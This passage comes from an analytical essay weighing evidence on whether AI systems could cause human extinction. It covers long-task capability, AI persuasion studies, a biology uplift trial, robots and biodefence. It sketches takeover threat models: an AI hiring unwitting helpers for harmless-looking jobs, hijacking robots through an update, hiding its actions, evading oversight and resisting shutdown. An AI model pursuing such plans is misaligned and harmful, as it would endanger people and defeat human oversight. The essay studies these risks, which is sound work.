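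AI systems have also become much better at long tasks. Chan and colleagues write that in 2023 the best systems could complete only AI research tasks that take human experts seconds, but they can now complete ones that take hours to days. Tentative extrapolations suggest that they will complete months-long projects by mid-2028. This makes short-term tools harder to separate from long-term planners, because a customer who wants a project finished will want a system that can plan it. But these tasks usually have clear measures of success, which most political strategies lack.

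Running a business is a closer test of Barak and Edelman's argument. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model manage a small shop in its office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because staff talked the model into giving them discounts. A later trial with newer models and better tools went more smoothly. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the first result is weak evidence about current systems, but it shows that a system can be good at individual tasks but poor at looking after its interests over several weeks.

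Barak and Edelman's proposal also works only if people add something to their tools. In chess, the best engines now play about as well alone as with a grandmaster's help. For the partnership to keep its advantage, people would have to remain better than AI at judging other people or choosing which goals to pursue. The proposal could also fail if people trusted tools that shared the hidden goals of the system they were trying to stop.

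### Tests of the abilities an attacker would need

Persuasion is one of RAND's four requirements, and AI systems already do well at it. In a June 2026 study, *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

Persuading someone to donate to a good cause, or to change their mind in one conversation, is much easier than getting a general to disobey orders. But a plan might not need anyone to do something that seemed wrong. An AI could divide the work into jobs that looked harmless, such as renting a warehouse or accepting a delivery, and pay people to do them. The study therefore supports the idea that an AI could recruit unwitting helpers, but it doesn't show whether the AI could keep thousands of them from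 telling each other what they knew.

Physical skill is harder to provide through a screen. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI chatbots and the internet or the internet alone. Both groups attempted a series of biology laboratory tasks over eight weeks. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core series, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without.

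These percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so the difference means very little. With so few successes, the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

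The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. It can't rule out a modest benefit, and newer models may give more help. The extinction scenarios also differ from the trial, because in them an AI would more likely hire experienced staff or use automated equipment than teach beginners. In the projects with robotic laboratories, people still did the setup and repairs, but the machines handled much of the routine work that beginners find difficult.

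Robots could eventually do both the physical work of carrying out a plan and the maintenance that keeps an AI running. RAND warns that a software update might one day be enough to make millions of widely used robots act for a hostile AI. The danger is limited at present because there are so few capable robots, but it would grow if companies automated power stations, mines and chip factories to save money. People would then have already solved the maintenance problem for the AI.

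Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at planning independently over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Nearly all of these abilities would help a system get into a position to act. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that a rogue system would then face many physical obstacles, which would give researchers chances to intervene.

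Checkpoints help less when an attack spreads without further effort by the attacker. Chan and colleagues expect attackers and defenders in computer security to speed up together, since both work mostly with software. In biology, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and travels with its hosts, while people have to make vaccines, transport them and give them to one person at a time. If AI shortened the design work equally for both sides, defenders would gain less than attackers.

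The COVID-19 pandemic shows how little of the delay comes from design. In January 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised it in December, by which time the disease had killed more than 1.6 million people. Even an infinitely fast designer would have saved only those few days, which is less time than better factories and quicker trials would have saved.

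Governments can prepare some defences without waiting for a design. Well-fitting masks and clean indoor air work against many airborne diseases, so governments can buy the equipment before they know which disease is coming. Isolation protected American Samoa from the 1918 flu pandemic without a vaccine or an effective treatment. These measures might not save most people from a deliberate attack, but preventing extinction only requires saving a few thousand until the danger passes. The danger might not pass if the attacker controlled the robots and the power supply by then.
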